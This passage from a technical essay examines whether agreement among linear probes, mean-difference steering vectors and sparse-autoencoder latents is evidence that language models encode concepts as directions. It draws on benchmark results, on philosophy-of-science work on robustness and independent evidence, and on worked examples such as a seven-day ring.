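Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ is the within-group covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. Each result is rescaled to length one. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for the covariance, like the Fisher discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. There were fewer texts than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse and λ must be above zero.

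They express λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension. In the earlier example, the mean difference is (2, 1). If the two variances are 1 and 4, τ is 2.5. The direction is then proportional to (2, 0.25) for the Fisher discriminant, (2, 0.54) at λ = τ, (2, 0.90) at λ = 10τ and (2, 1) for the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions along the path in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones as the continuation of "Overall, the experience was".

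They first measured the shift that the mean difference caused at a small strength on 200 neutral sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. To hold this side effect fixed, they recorded every other direction's steering effect at the strength that caused the same shift.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes lay near λ = τ, while the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table shows the best probe's AUROC and, for the direction at λ = τ, the steering effect as a share of the mean difference's effect. The last column comes from a control in which the probe and the steering used matched texts.

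| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering at λ = τ | Steering at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

The control matters most for sentiment. In the main experiment the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. With those texts, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts this gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did, in all six combinations. (The 130 per cent for Gemma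 mostly reflects a mean difference that steered much less well without the original instruction in the prompt.)

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction lay further towards the mean difference than the best probing direction did. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. In 55 combinations, the directions statistically tied for best at probing did not overlap with those tied for best at steering.

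The mean difference was also a much worse probe than the best direction on the path. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.89. In Gemma it scored only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering with it worked. Directions at the probe end of the path had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, although both came from the same labelled activations. These figures apply to the formula above, and a probe trained by logistic regression on so few texts can point in a different direction.

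### Agreement across models

In the same study, Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. Since the models have different activation spaces, they fitted linear maps between the spaces on neutral text. They could apply the map from model A to model B directly to a steering vector, because it is a displacement. A probe scores activations, so they mapped B's activations into A's space and applied A's probe there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the map from B to A.

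Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. But nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed beforehand. The comparison also favours probes, because AUROC flattens out near 1. On a scale that doesn't flatten out, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and did better than the mean differences in nine cases. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. The 12 cases come from only three models and two concepts.

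Cosine can be a poor guide to a vector's steering effect, as two of the transfers show. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no better than with shuffled labels, yet they steered Gemma 72 and 70 per cent as strongly as its own vector. Gemma's mean difference is a poor sentiment probe, so most of its length probably lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, and the carried vectors lacked that part.

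### AxBench and later comparisons

Wu and colleagues' AxBench benchmark had already found a split between detection and steering in early 2025, for many more concepts. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, had a language model write texts for each, and tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model graded the steered responses from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a response that fails on any one of them scores low. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

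| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier using word counts only | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference has more than twice the probe's steering score. Using labelled texts to choose the SAE latent raises its AUROC by 0.22 and slightly lowers its steering score. Comparing only the AUROCs of the three methods would have suggested close agreement.

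Even the agreement on detection is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that counts words and uses no activations reaches 0.914. Vocabulary alone is enough to identify most concepts in these texts, so any competent method will find them.

Wu and colleagues concede that the SAE scores partly reflect the automatic descriptions, which tend to name individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Sadeghi and Becker question AxBench's practice of scoring a text by its highest-scoring token. In their data, this lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 compared with using the last token's score. But they had estimated their directions at the last token, so the loss may not apply to AxBench's probes, which are trained on every token.

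Liu and colleagues challenge the low ranking of SAEs for steering. They built steering vectors from large sets of 100 to 1,500 latents and compared four existing methods of choosing the latents. In five of six combinations of model and task, at least one of these methods beat both the probe and the mean difference. For removing toxic language from Llama-2-7B's output, for example, the success rates were 72 to 81 per cent for the SAE methods, 71 per cent for the probe and 68 per cent for the mean difference.

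The probe also steered better than the mean difference in four of the six combinations, contrary to AxBench. Liu and colleagues report fluency but do not hold the side effect fixed, so some of these differences may come from stronger interventions. The improved SAE vectors are also sums over many latents, so their success is not evidence that a single latent matches the probe.

### Comparing latents with probes and steering vectors

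Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine between individual latents and a probe trained on the same activations. They ranked the latents by how strongly their activity differed between the contrasting texts. The cosine fell roughly exponentially with rank, so a few top latents were fairly close to the probe and most of the rest were not. Some low-ranked latents were also close to it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents.

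Sometimes a probe succeeds but no SAE latent matches it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network trained on physics data. A linear probe predicts whether the reconstructed angle of an event will be inaccurate, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passes the validation tests for that property. A probe can combine all 256 numbers of the activation, so it can succeed even if the SAE has no matching latent.

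The latents depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) pairs up the latents of SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. The pairs' average cosine similarity falls as the number of latents grows, and rises with longer training. A match can also be asymmetric. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs from different starting values on children's stories and found a latent in each of two SAEs that was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". Their matching procedure assigned 99 per cent of the first latent's activity on family stories to the second, but this accounted for only 55 per cent of the second latent's activity.

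Another approach is to feed a steering vector into the SAE and see which latents become active. Wu and colleagues list an attempt of this kind by Mayne, Yang and Mahdi among several studies of SAE steering with mixed results. The encoder formula shows two reasons why this is difficult. Suppose that a latent for praise and a latent for complaint have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, encoder weights equal to those directions, and offsets of −1. The steering vector 3d₁ − 3d₂ gives the praise latent an activity of 3 − 1 = 2. The complaint latent gets −3 − 1 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the decomposition loses half of the vector. Rescaling the vector to length one keeps its direction but switches the praise latent off too, because 0.71 − 1 is negative. The encoder learned its offsets from whole activations, while a steering vector is a difference between two averages.

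Running the SAE on the texts first and subtracting afterwards avoids both problems. If ē₁ and ē₀ are the average reconstruction errors on texts with and without the concept, then

μ₁ − μ₀ = Σⱼ(average zⱼ with the concept − average zⱼ without it)dⱼ + (ē₁ − ē₀)

where Σⱼ means a sum over all latents. This holds for any SAE and any labels. A weighted sum of enough latents will therefore resemble the mean difference whenever the reconstruction is good, even if no latent in the sum stands for the concept. Only a match with one latent, or very few, says anything about how the model encodes it.

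### How strong the agreement is

Premise 1 is safest when the methods are compared by how they classify texts. Given the same labelled texts, a probe, a mean difference and a well-chosen sparse autoencoder latent often separate the classes about equally well, although the mean difference in Gemma is an exception. On easy texts, word counts can do nearly as well.

Agreement between directions is moderate at best. Tigges and colleagues found nearly the same sentiment direction with five methods, but Sadeghi and Becker's cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 mean that a direction near the probe end shares only 6 to 21 per cent of its squared length with the mean difference. That is far more than random directions would share, but the algebra makes this cosine positive for any labels, so less of the overlap needs explaining than the comparison with random directions suggests. Agreement on effects is weaker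 still and varies with the model, the texts and how researchers measure steering. A claim that all three methods have found the same direction needs its own measured cosines and a shuffled-label baseline, and similar AUROCs are not a substitute for these.

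## What makes one method's evidence independent of another's

The second premise of the argument from agreement is that the methods would be unlikely to match unless the model represented the concept in that way. Whether this is true depends on how the methods can go wrong. Even a mercury thermometer and an infrared one will both overstate a room's temperature if someone takes both readings just above a radiator. Philosophers of science have long argued about what kind of difference between methods makes their agreement informative.

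### Models that share a core assumption

Much of the debate goes back to the population biologist Richard Levins. Any usable mathematical model of an ecosystem contains simplifications that biologists know to be false, so a result may come from the biology in the model or from one of the simplifications. In 1966 Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. He called a result a robust theorem if the models still agreed on it despite their differences. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) treats this passage as the starting point of the current discussion.

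A standard example is the Volterra principle: a poison that kills predators and prey in proportion to their numbers leaves more prey and fewer predators. Lehtinen describes in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* how Lotka and Volterra first derived it from equations in which prey cannot hide. Later modellers derived it from equations in which prey can hide, so the principle does not depend on that simplification. But every model in the family shares the core assumption that more prey means faster growth for the predators and more predators means slower growth for the prey.

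*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extended the idea from models to experiments, measurements and the senses, and supported it with a simple calculation. If each of m methods has probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is pᵐ. Three such methods, each wrong one time in ten, would all be wrong one time in a thousand.

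The calculation is badly wrong if the errors have a common cause. Suppose that a common fault makes all three methods wrong at once in 5 per cent of cases, and that other, independent errors bring each method's total to 10 per cent. All three are then wrong in just over 5 per cent of cases, about fifty times as often as if all their errors were independent. Adding more methods with the same fault cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

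Wimsatt called the result of such a mistake "illusory robustness" and warned that even the best investigators can miss it for a long time. His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Biologists had built a variety of mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would matter only in rare circumstances. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction, over a wide range of conditions.

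This led Wade to re-examine the models, and he found five assumptions widely shared among the twelve he surveyed. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. All five assumptions were biologically wrong, and each alone made group selection look weaker. One was that a single gene location controls the trait under selection, whereas in Wade's beetles several did. Another was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, which leaves out the larger source of selection. A third amounted to assuming that inheritance between groups blends their traits, which makes group-level evolution practically impossible.

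The modellers had no common motive, since some were sympathetic to group selection and others sceptical. Wimsatt traces their shared assumptions to shared habits of simplification, especially the habit of thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can be neutral about the linear representation hypothesis and still use a probe, a mean difference and an SAE, all of which return vectors.

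In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that Levins's procedure rules out independence because it requires the models to share an assumption. The models are not logically independent either, since if one assumes random mating and another assumes assortative mating, the truth of the first means the second is false. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach states the objection in terms of probability: once a core assumption has yielded a result with one set of simplifications, we should expect it to yield the same result with another. So it is always possible, as Orzack and Sober put it, that robustness "simply reflects something common among the frameworks and not something about the world".

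They also objected that robustness is a nonempirical kind of confirmation, since deriving a result again adds no observation. This objection doesn't apply to interpretability, where each method takes its input from a real network and can fail on it, but the objection about shared assumptions does. Houkes and colleagues allow that using many modelling frameworks may ease that worry, because the frameworks are unlikely all to share the same assumption, but whether they do is an empirical question. Tigges and colleagues' five methods for finding a sentiment direction all return a direction, so adding a sixth method of the same kind would not test whether sentiment is represented as one.

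### Different instruments and different errors

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two things that people mean by "independent". Methods have ontic independence if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, as a light microscope and an electron microscope do. Conditional probabilistic independence concerns the results instead. It requires that, once we know whether the hypothesis H is true, one result E₁ tells us nothing more about the other result E₂:

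P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

The same equation must hold if H is false, and each result must support H when taken alone.

When these conditions hold, likelihood ratios multiply. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false, and multiplying the prior odds of H by this ratio gives the new odds. Two results with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, which raises the probability of H from 50 per cent to 90 per cent.

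Stegenga and Menon give two historical cases in which a common step undermined ontic independence. In one, cell biologists in the 1950s and 1960s saw a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, using both light and electron microscopes and several ways of fixing the cells. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artefact. The observations had relied on the same sample preparation technique.

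In the other case, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty correctly reported in 1944 that DNA is the substance that turns one type of bacterium into another. They had six kinds of evidence, including its chemical composition, its molecular weight and the effects of enzymes on it. Critics replied that all six tests used material isolated and purified in the same way, and that the chemical tests of the day could miss up to 5 per cent of protein. Until someone dealt with the purification problem, the six tests gave the hypothesis less support than six independent ones would have. Likewise, finding an assumption that probes and SAEs share weakens the support their agreement provides, but doesn't show that the model's encoding is nonlinear.

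Methods always share some assumptions, and Stegenga and Menon do not regard this as a problem if the assumptions are well established. For example, nobody doubts two microscopes on the grounds that both depend on wave optics. But researchers cannot treat the assumption that a concept has a direction as well established when they are comparing methods to find out whether it does.

Ontic independence is also not enough, as Stegenga and Menon show with an invented murder case. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla. A hair at the scene shows that the murderer is blond, and a blood test shows type A blood. Each trait is found in 60 per cent of the suspects from La Jolla and 40 per cent of the others, so either finding alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. However, only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40 per cent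 of the others, so together the two findings lower the probability to 33 per cent, although the hair analysis and the blood test have nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but it shows why listing differences between an SAE and a probe, such as their training objectives and their use of labels, cannot establish that their results are independent in the sense that matters.

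### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks conditional independence is the wrong standard, because good scientific evidence often fails to meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The physicist Jean Perrin later used varied observations of this motion as evidence for unseen movements within the liquid. Suppose Perrin was wrong and some vital force in living matter moved the grains. Seeing the pollen of one species move would then make us expect the same of another species, so the two results are not independent if Perrin's hypothesis is false, even though both belong in his argument.

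Brown's experiments eliminated other explanations one at a time. He first suspected that the unusual size and shape of the grains caused the motion, until he saw the pollen of other plants move too. A vital force remained possible until he saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were nearly identical apart from the choice of powder.

Schupbach therefore proposes a different criterion: a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis leads us to expect that it will agree with the earlier ones, and some rival explanation of the agreement so far leads us to expect that it won't. Other differences between the methods are irrelevant. Stegenga and Menon defend conditional independence as a sound account of one kind of independent evidence, but they concede that researchers often can't tell whether they have it.

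Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the criterion fits Brown's experiments but argues that it fails for a large class of models. She criticizes an application of it to climate science. Suppose that two climate models represent cloud formation in incompatible ways and both predict strong warming. Strong warming in the real world cannot by itself explain why the models predict it. The explanation has to be that the warming is real and that both models are adequate for detecting it, and not merely by luck.

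Harris then argues that if the treatment of clouds matters to the result, at most one of the models can be adequate, so this explanation is impossible. If it does not matter, the two models were bound to agree, so no rival explanation could have predicted disagreement. She concludes that the criterion is also of no use to scientists who are unsure whether it matters, because they know that one of these two problems applies.

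She illustrates the dilemma with witnesses to a murder. In Room A, exactly one person saw it, but the detective doesn't know who. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. If everyone in Room A independently names the same suspect, this is strong evidence, because one of them is the real witness. In Room B, the detective learns nothing after the first answer. Schupbach's criterion correctly gives no weight to the repeated answers in Room B, but it cannot explain the value of agreement in Room A.

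Lehtinen, responding to a 2021 paper by Harris, keeps the idea of eliminating rivals but changes Schupbach's version of it. Schupbach's proof requires the favoured hypothesis to make the next agreement almost certain. Lehtinen objects that modellers who are almost certain of the next result can learn very little from it. In his account, a new derivation helps only if it removes a simplification that someone seriously suspected of producing the result. This offers a way out of the dilemma, since modellers who don't know whether the treatment of clouds matters have the doubt he requires. The new derivation strengthens the link between the core assumption and the result, but only empirical evidence can show that the result holds in the world.

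Even this limited gain is disputed. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that a successful derivation is a logical truth, and that learning a logical truth cannot change a probability. Lehtinen replies that this holds only for reasoners who already know everything their assumptions imply, and that real modellers do not.

Interpretability is closer to Brown's experiments than to climate modelling, because its methods work on activations from the network that the hypothesis is about. Schupbach's criterion is therefore usable here, but some comparisons resemble Room B. For example, if an SAE reconstructs activations well, a weighted sum of all its latents will match the mean difference whatever the labels are.

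### Three rival explanations

Suppose that a probe, a mean difference and an SAE latent all point the same way, and that the favoured hypothesis is that the model represents sentiment as this direction. A shuffled-label baseline can deal with the possibility that they match by chance. Three other explanations remain:

- **Shared linear form.** The model represents sentiment in some other way, for example along a curve, and each method returns a vector that roughly fits it.
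- **Shared contrast data.** The positive and negative texts also differ in something else, such as length or topic, and the methods have found that instead.
- **Structure already in the input.** The words alone separate the two sets of texts, and the activations preserve this separation whether or not the model computes anything about sentiment.

Following Schupbach, we can ask of each method whether it would have disagreed with the others if one of these explanations had been true.

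| Rival explanation | Linear probe | Mean difference | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared linear form | Not if some direction still separates the texts | Not if the averages still differ along that direction | Possibly, if several latents divide the concept among them |
| Shared contrast data | No | Not as a vector; possibly when used for steering | Not if the same texts select the latent; possibly if other texts do |
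| Structure already in the input | No | Not as a vector; not reliably when used for steering | No, since the SAE learns from activations with the same structure |

The probe's success rules out an encoding with no linear trace of sentiment. But a curved encoding can leave a linear trace, so the probe and the mean difference can both succeed on it.

The SAE learns its latents without labels, so it seems the most independent of the three methods when they share contrast data. Researchers usually lose this advantage when they choose a latent using that data. For example, if the positive reviews are longer than the negative ones and the SAE has a latent for length, that latent may well be the one that best separates the reviews. Choosing the latent with different texts, in which length and sentiment are uncorrelated, would make it possible for the SAE's result to differ from those of the other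 methods.

Steering is another check on the contrast data. If adding the mean difference makes the model's output longer but no more positive, the vector is not a sentiment vector. Steering is less useful for ruling out structure in the input as the explanation, because a vector that only reflects the presence of positive words may also make the model produce more of them.

Saurez and colleagues' comparison shows why one should name the rival explanation before calling two methods independent. They kept the class names out of the SAEs' training text, so the match cannot be due to latents that depend on the names themselves. But the match could still come from the methods' shared linear form, since both use directions to describe the activations of the same attention heads.

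Suppose the three methods have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing if the model represents sentiment as a direction, and also a 90 per cent chance if it represents sentiment along a curve. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a researcher who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still think so after seeing the methods agree. If the chance of agreement under the curved encoding were only 30 per cent, the ratio would be 3 and the probability of a direction would rise to 75 per cent. To know whether agreement supports the favoured hypothesis, researchers therefore have to estimate the chance of agreement under the rival as well.

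### What agreement supports if the concept has a direction

Agreement between methods that doesn't change the support for the linear hypothesis can still be informative about something else. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that deriving a result R from several models with a common core C strengthens the conditional claim "if C, then R", because it shows that R does not depend on the simplifications that vary between the models. Any further assumption that all the models share remains untested, and if it is false, R may be false too. High confidence in R requires every assumption in the models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant.

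Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also differ in some of their assumptions. If all three find the same direction for sentiment, that direction is unlikely to be an artefact of the probe's adjustment for variance or the SAE's sparsity penalty. Their agreement is therefore evidence that this is the right direction if sentiment has one, but not that sentiment has one, because all three methods assume it does.

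We can extend the earlier calculation to show both effects at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that sentiment has a direction, and that if it has one, the direction is equally likely to be d₁ or d₂. As before, the methods agree 90 per cent of the time whether or not there is a direction. If there is one, nine in ten agreements are on the correct candidate. If there is none, the agreements split evenly between d₁ and d₂.

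The methods now agree on d₁. The probability of this was 0.9 × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.45 if sentiment has a direction and 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 if it has none, so the agreement leaves the probability that sentiment has a direction at 50 per cent. It does raise the probability that the direction is d₁, given that there is one, from 50 to 90 per cent.

In Room A, unanimous answers identify the murderer because the detective already knows that someone in the room saw the crime. Without that knowledge, the detective couldn't rule out that everyone had read the same newspaper. For agreement among probes, mean differences and SAEs to identify a concept's direction in the same way, we would already need to know that the concept has one.

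Even the claim that the methods have found the direction for sentiment, if sentiment is encoded as one, requires suitable texts. If the positive reviews are also longer, all three methods may agree on the direction for length, although sentiment has a different one. Better contrast data can remove that problem, but testing whether sentiment is encoded as a direction requires a method that could have returned something else, or an intervention whose outcome would differ if the encoding were curved.

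## How all three methods can find the same direction when the variable is not a direction

Agreement is evidence against a curved encoding only if the methods would probably disagree on one. A probe and a mean difference computed from the same labelled texts can agree even when the encoding is curved, because the angle between them depends only on the mean difference and how the activations vary. An SAE learns from other text and could disagree with both, but researchers usually choose its latent using the same labels.

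### The angle between a probe and a mean difference

Let v be the mean difference and Σ the within-group covariance matrix. The Fisher discriminant, the closed-form probe from the earlier examples, is

w = Σ⁻¹v

Sadeghi and Becker explain that a probe trained by logistic regression has this same direction if there are enough texts and both groups have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance. With fewer texts than dimensions, a lightly penalised logistic probe tends instead towards the direction that separates the groups by the widest margin.

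Each group of activations can be pictured as an elongated cloud whose axes are the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions that Σ stretches without turning. Multiplying v by Σ⁻¹ divides the component of v along each axis by the variance along that axis. If v lies along a single axis, this changes only its length, so the probe and the mean difference point the same way. If v has components along several axes with different variances, the probe tilts towards the axes with less variance.

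Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the two directions coincide only when the variance is equal in all directions. That condition is necessary for them to coincide for every concept, but for a single concept it is enough that v is an eigenvector of Σ.

When they do not coincide, there is still a limit to how far apart they can be. Let S be the largest variance along any axis, s the smallest, and κ = S/s their ratio, known as the condition number. Then

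cosine of v and w ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

To see why, take any axis and call its variance t. Since t lies between s and S, the product (S − t)(t − s) cannot be negative, which rearranges to t² + Ss ≤ (S + s)t. Now multiply this by the square of w's component along the axis and add up over all axes. Because v = Σw, each component of v is t times the matching component of w, and the sum becomes

‖v‖² + Ss‖w‖² ≤ (S + s)(v·w)

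The left side is at least 2√(Ss)·‖v‖·‖w‖, since x² + y² is never less than 2xy. Dividing both sides by (S + s)·‖v‖·‖w‖ gives the bound.

If the largest variance is four times the smallest, the cosine is at least 0.8 for any concept and any labels. In the earlier example, with variances of 1 and 4 and a mean difference of (2, 1), it is 0.94. A mean difference of (1, 2) would make it exactly 0.8. When the ratio κ is 100, the bound drops to about 0.2, which guarantees little more than a positive cosine.

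With fewer texts than dimensions, the smallest variance in the sample is zero and κ is infinite. Adding λ to the variance along every axis, as Sadeghi and Becker do on their path from the probe to the mean difference, changes κ to (S + λ)/(s + λ). Suppose s is zero and S is 99 times the average variance τ. With λ = τ, κ is 100 and the cosine can be as low as 0.2. With λ = 1,000τ, κ is 1.1 and the cosine must exceed 0.99. A heavily regularised probe therefore matches the mean difference by construction.

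### From the probe back to the mean difference

Neuroscientists encountered the same two directions earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a brain signal is in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In these terms, a linear probe is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern.

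Their example has two measurement channels. The average readings are (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so the mean difference is (3, 0) and the second channel carries no signal. The within-group covariance matrix has the rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), giving the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated and adding the second cancels some of the noise in the first. The correlation between score and label rises from 0.83 with the first channel alone to 0.92 with both.

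The cosine between this classifier and the mean difference is 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. The condition number is about 20, which gives a lower bound of 0.43 on the cosine, so the two directions are almost as far apart as they can be. The two methods find different directions even though the concept is a direction by construction, since the data consist of the label times a fixed vector, plus noise.

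Multiplying the probe by the total covariance matrix C, computed from both groups together, recovers the mean difference. In the example C has the rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which points along (3, 0). In general, if p is the share of texts with the concept, then C is Σ plus a term for the gap between the groups, and

Cw = Σw + p(1 − p)(v·w)v = [1 + p(1 − p)(v·w)]·v

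The bracket is a positive number, so Cw always has the direction of v.

Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that for any linear probe, regardless of training method, Cw is the covariance between the activations and the probe's score. When the score follows the labels closely, Cw is close to the covariance between the activations and the labels. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that with yes-or-no labels, the pattern computed this way is exactly the difference of means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the Fisher discriminant to show that the correction completely removes suppressor variables, the term for inputs like the empty second channel.

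So a researcher who has the covariance matrix and one of the two directions can calculate the other without looking at any more texts. If the two directions match, that shows only that the mean difference lies near an axis of the cloud. The calculation is the same whether or not the concept is a direction.

The two directions still aren't interchangeable. Fel and colleagues point out that another linear probe can still read the concept after the probe direction is deleted from the activations, but not after the mean difference is deleted. In the two-channel example, deleting the probe direction (1, 2) leaves a direction whose score still has a correlation of 0.79 with the label, while deleting the mean difference (1, 0) leaves only the empty channel.

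Fel and colleagues also place the probe's direction (the Fisher direction) and the mean difference on a single scale. Among all directions of length one, the Fisher direction has the highest squared correlation with the label, and the mean difference has the highest product of that squared correlation and the variance along the direction. Giving variance still more weight eventually yields the direction of greatest variance, which ignores the labels. They tested directions along this scale on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background (land or water) is correlated with the type of bird. They trained classifiers on a frozen vision model, with a penalty for relying on the background along the chosen direction, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. Accuracy was 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a nonlinear one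 with the Fisher direction, and above 94 per cent for both with the mean difference. Fel and colleagues suggest that the Fisher direction failed because activations vary little along it, so the classifier could still use the background along other directions.

### How choosing a latent favours a match

Suppose that a researcher picks the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. Write Δⱼ for that difference in latent j. As shown earlier, any SAE satisfies

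v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + (difference in average reconstruction error)

If the decoder directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the average error is the same in both groups, taking the dot product with dⱼ leaves only one term:

dⱼ·v = Δⱼ

The cosine between a latent's decoder direction and the mean difference is then Δⱼ/‖v‖. If three latents have activity differences of 6, 3 and 2 and the rest have none, the mean difference has a length of √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7, and the cosines are 0.86, 0.43 and 0.29. The latent with the largest activity difference is therefore the one whose decoder direction is closest to the mean difference. Real decoder directions overlap when there are more latents than dimensions, so the two rankings can differ, but selecting by activity difference still tends to favor latents close to the mean difference.

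This derivation does not depend on what the labels mean. If the texts were split at random, the same rule would return the latent closest to that split's mean difference. The fact that the chosen latent is the closest is therefore not evidence, though its cosine similarity to the mean difference can be if it exceeds the shuffled-label baseline.

Other selection rules lean towards the probe. Fel and colleagues, looking through an SAE trained on chest X-rays, ranked latents by how far their AUROC for the label was from 0.5. For Gaussian groups with the same covariance, and leaving the ReLU aside, a latent's AUROC rises with

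(eⱼ·v) / √(eⱼ·Σeⱼ)

where eⱼ is its row of encoder weights. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that makes this ratio as large as possible, so ranking by AUROC favours latents whose encoder weights resemble the probe. A researcher who selects by AUROC and then reports that the latent's activity agrees with a probe has partly measured the selection rule.

### Seven days on a ring

In the two-channel example the concept was a direction and the methods disagreed. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that a model represents the day of the week as a position on a ring, with the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius one. We label Saturday and Sunday as positive and the other days as negative, with equally many texts for each day, and turn the circle so that the midpoint of the weekend is on the right:

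| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 0.90 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Monday | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.62 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 0.22 | −0.97 |

The weekend days average (0.90, 0) and the others (−0.36, 0), so the mean difference is (1.26, 0). Within the groups, the variance is 0.18 along the first coordinate and 0.50 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The Fisher discriminant divides 1.26 by 0.18 and 0 by 0.50, which leaves the direction unchanged, so the cosine between the probe and the mean difference is exactly 1.

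This result follows from symmetry, without any arithmetic. Flipping the circle top to bottom swaps Saturday with Sunday, Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Thursday, and leaves Wednesday in place. The weekend and weekday groups stay the same, so a direction computed from them must stay the same too, which means it must be horizontal. The same argument applies to a penalised logistic probe.

The probe also classifies every day correctly. Along this direction, Saturday and Sunday score 0.90 and their nearest neighbours, Monday and Friday, score 0.22, so a threshold halfway between, at 0.56, separates the weekend from the weekdays.

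Hindupur and colleagues showed that a ReLU SAE latent can single out a concept if a flat boundary separates it from everything else, as one does here. A latent with encoder weights (1, 0), an offset of −0.56 and decoder direction (1, 0) has an activity of 0.34 on Saturday and Sunday and zero on the other five days. All three methods now return the same direction and pick out the weekend without a mistake.

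The agreement shows that "weekend" can be read linearly from these activations along this direction. But the model has no separate one-dimensional variable for the weekend, because the only variable in this example is the day, and the weekend is an arc of the ring.

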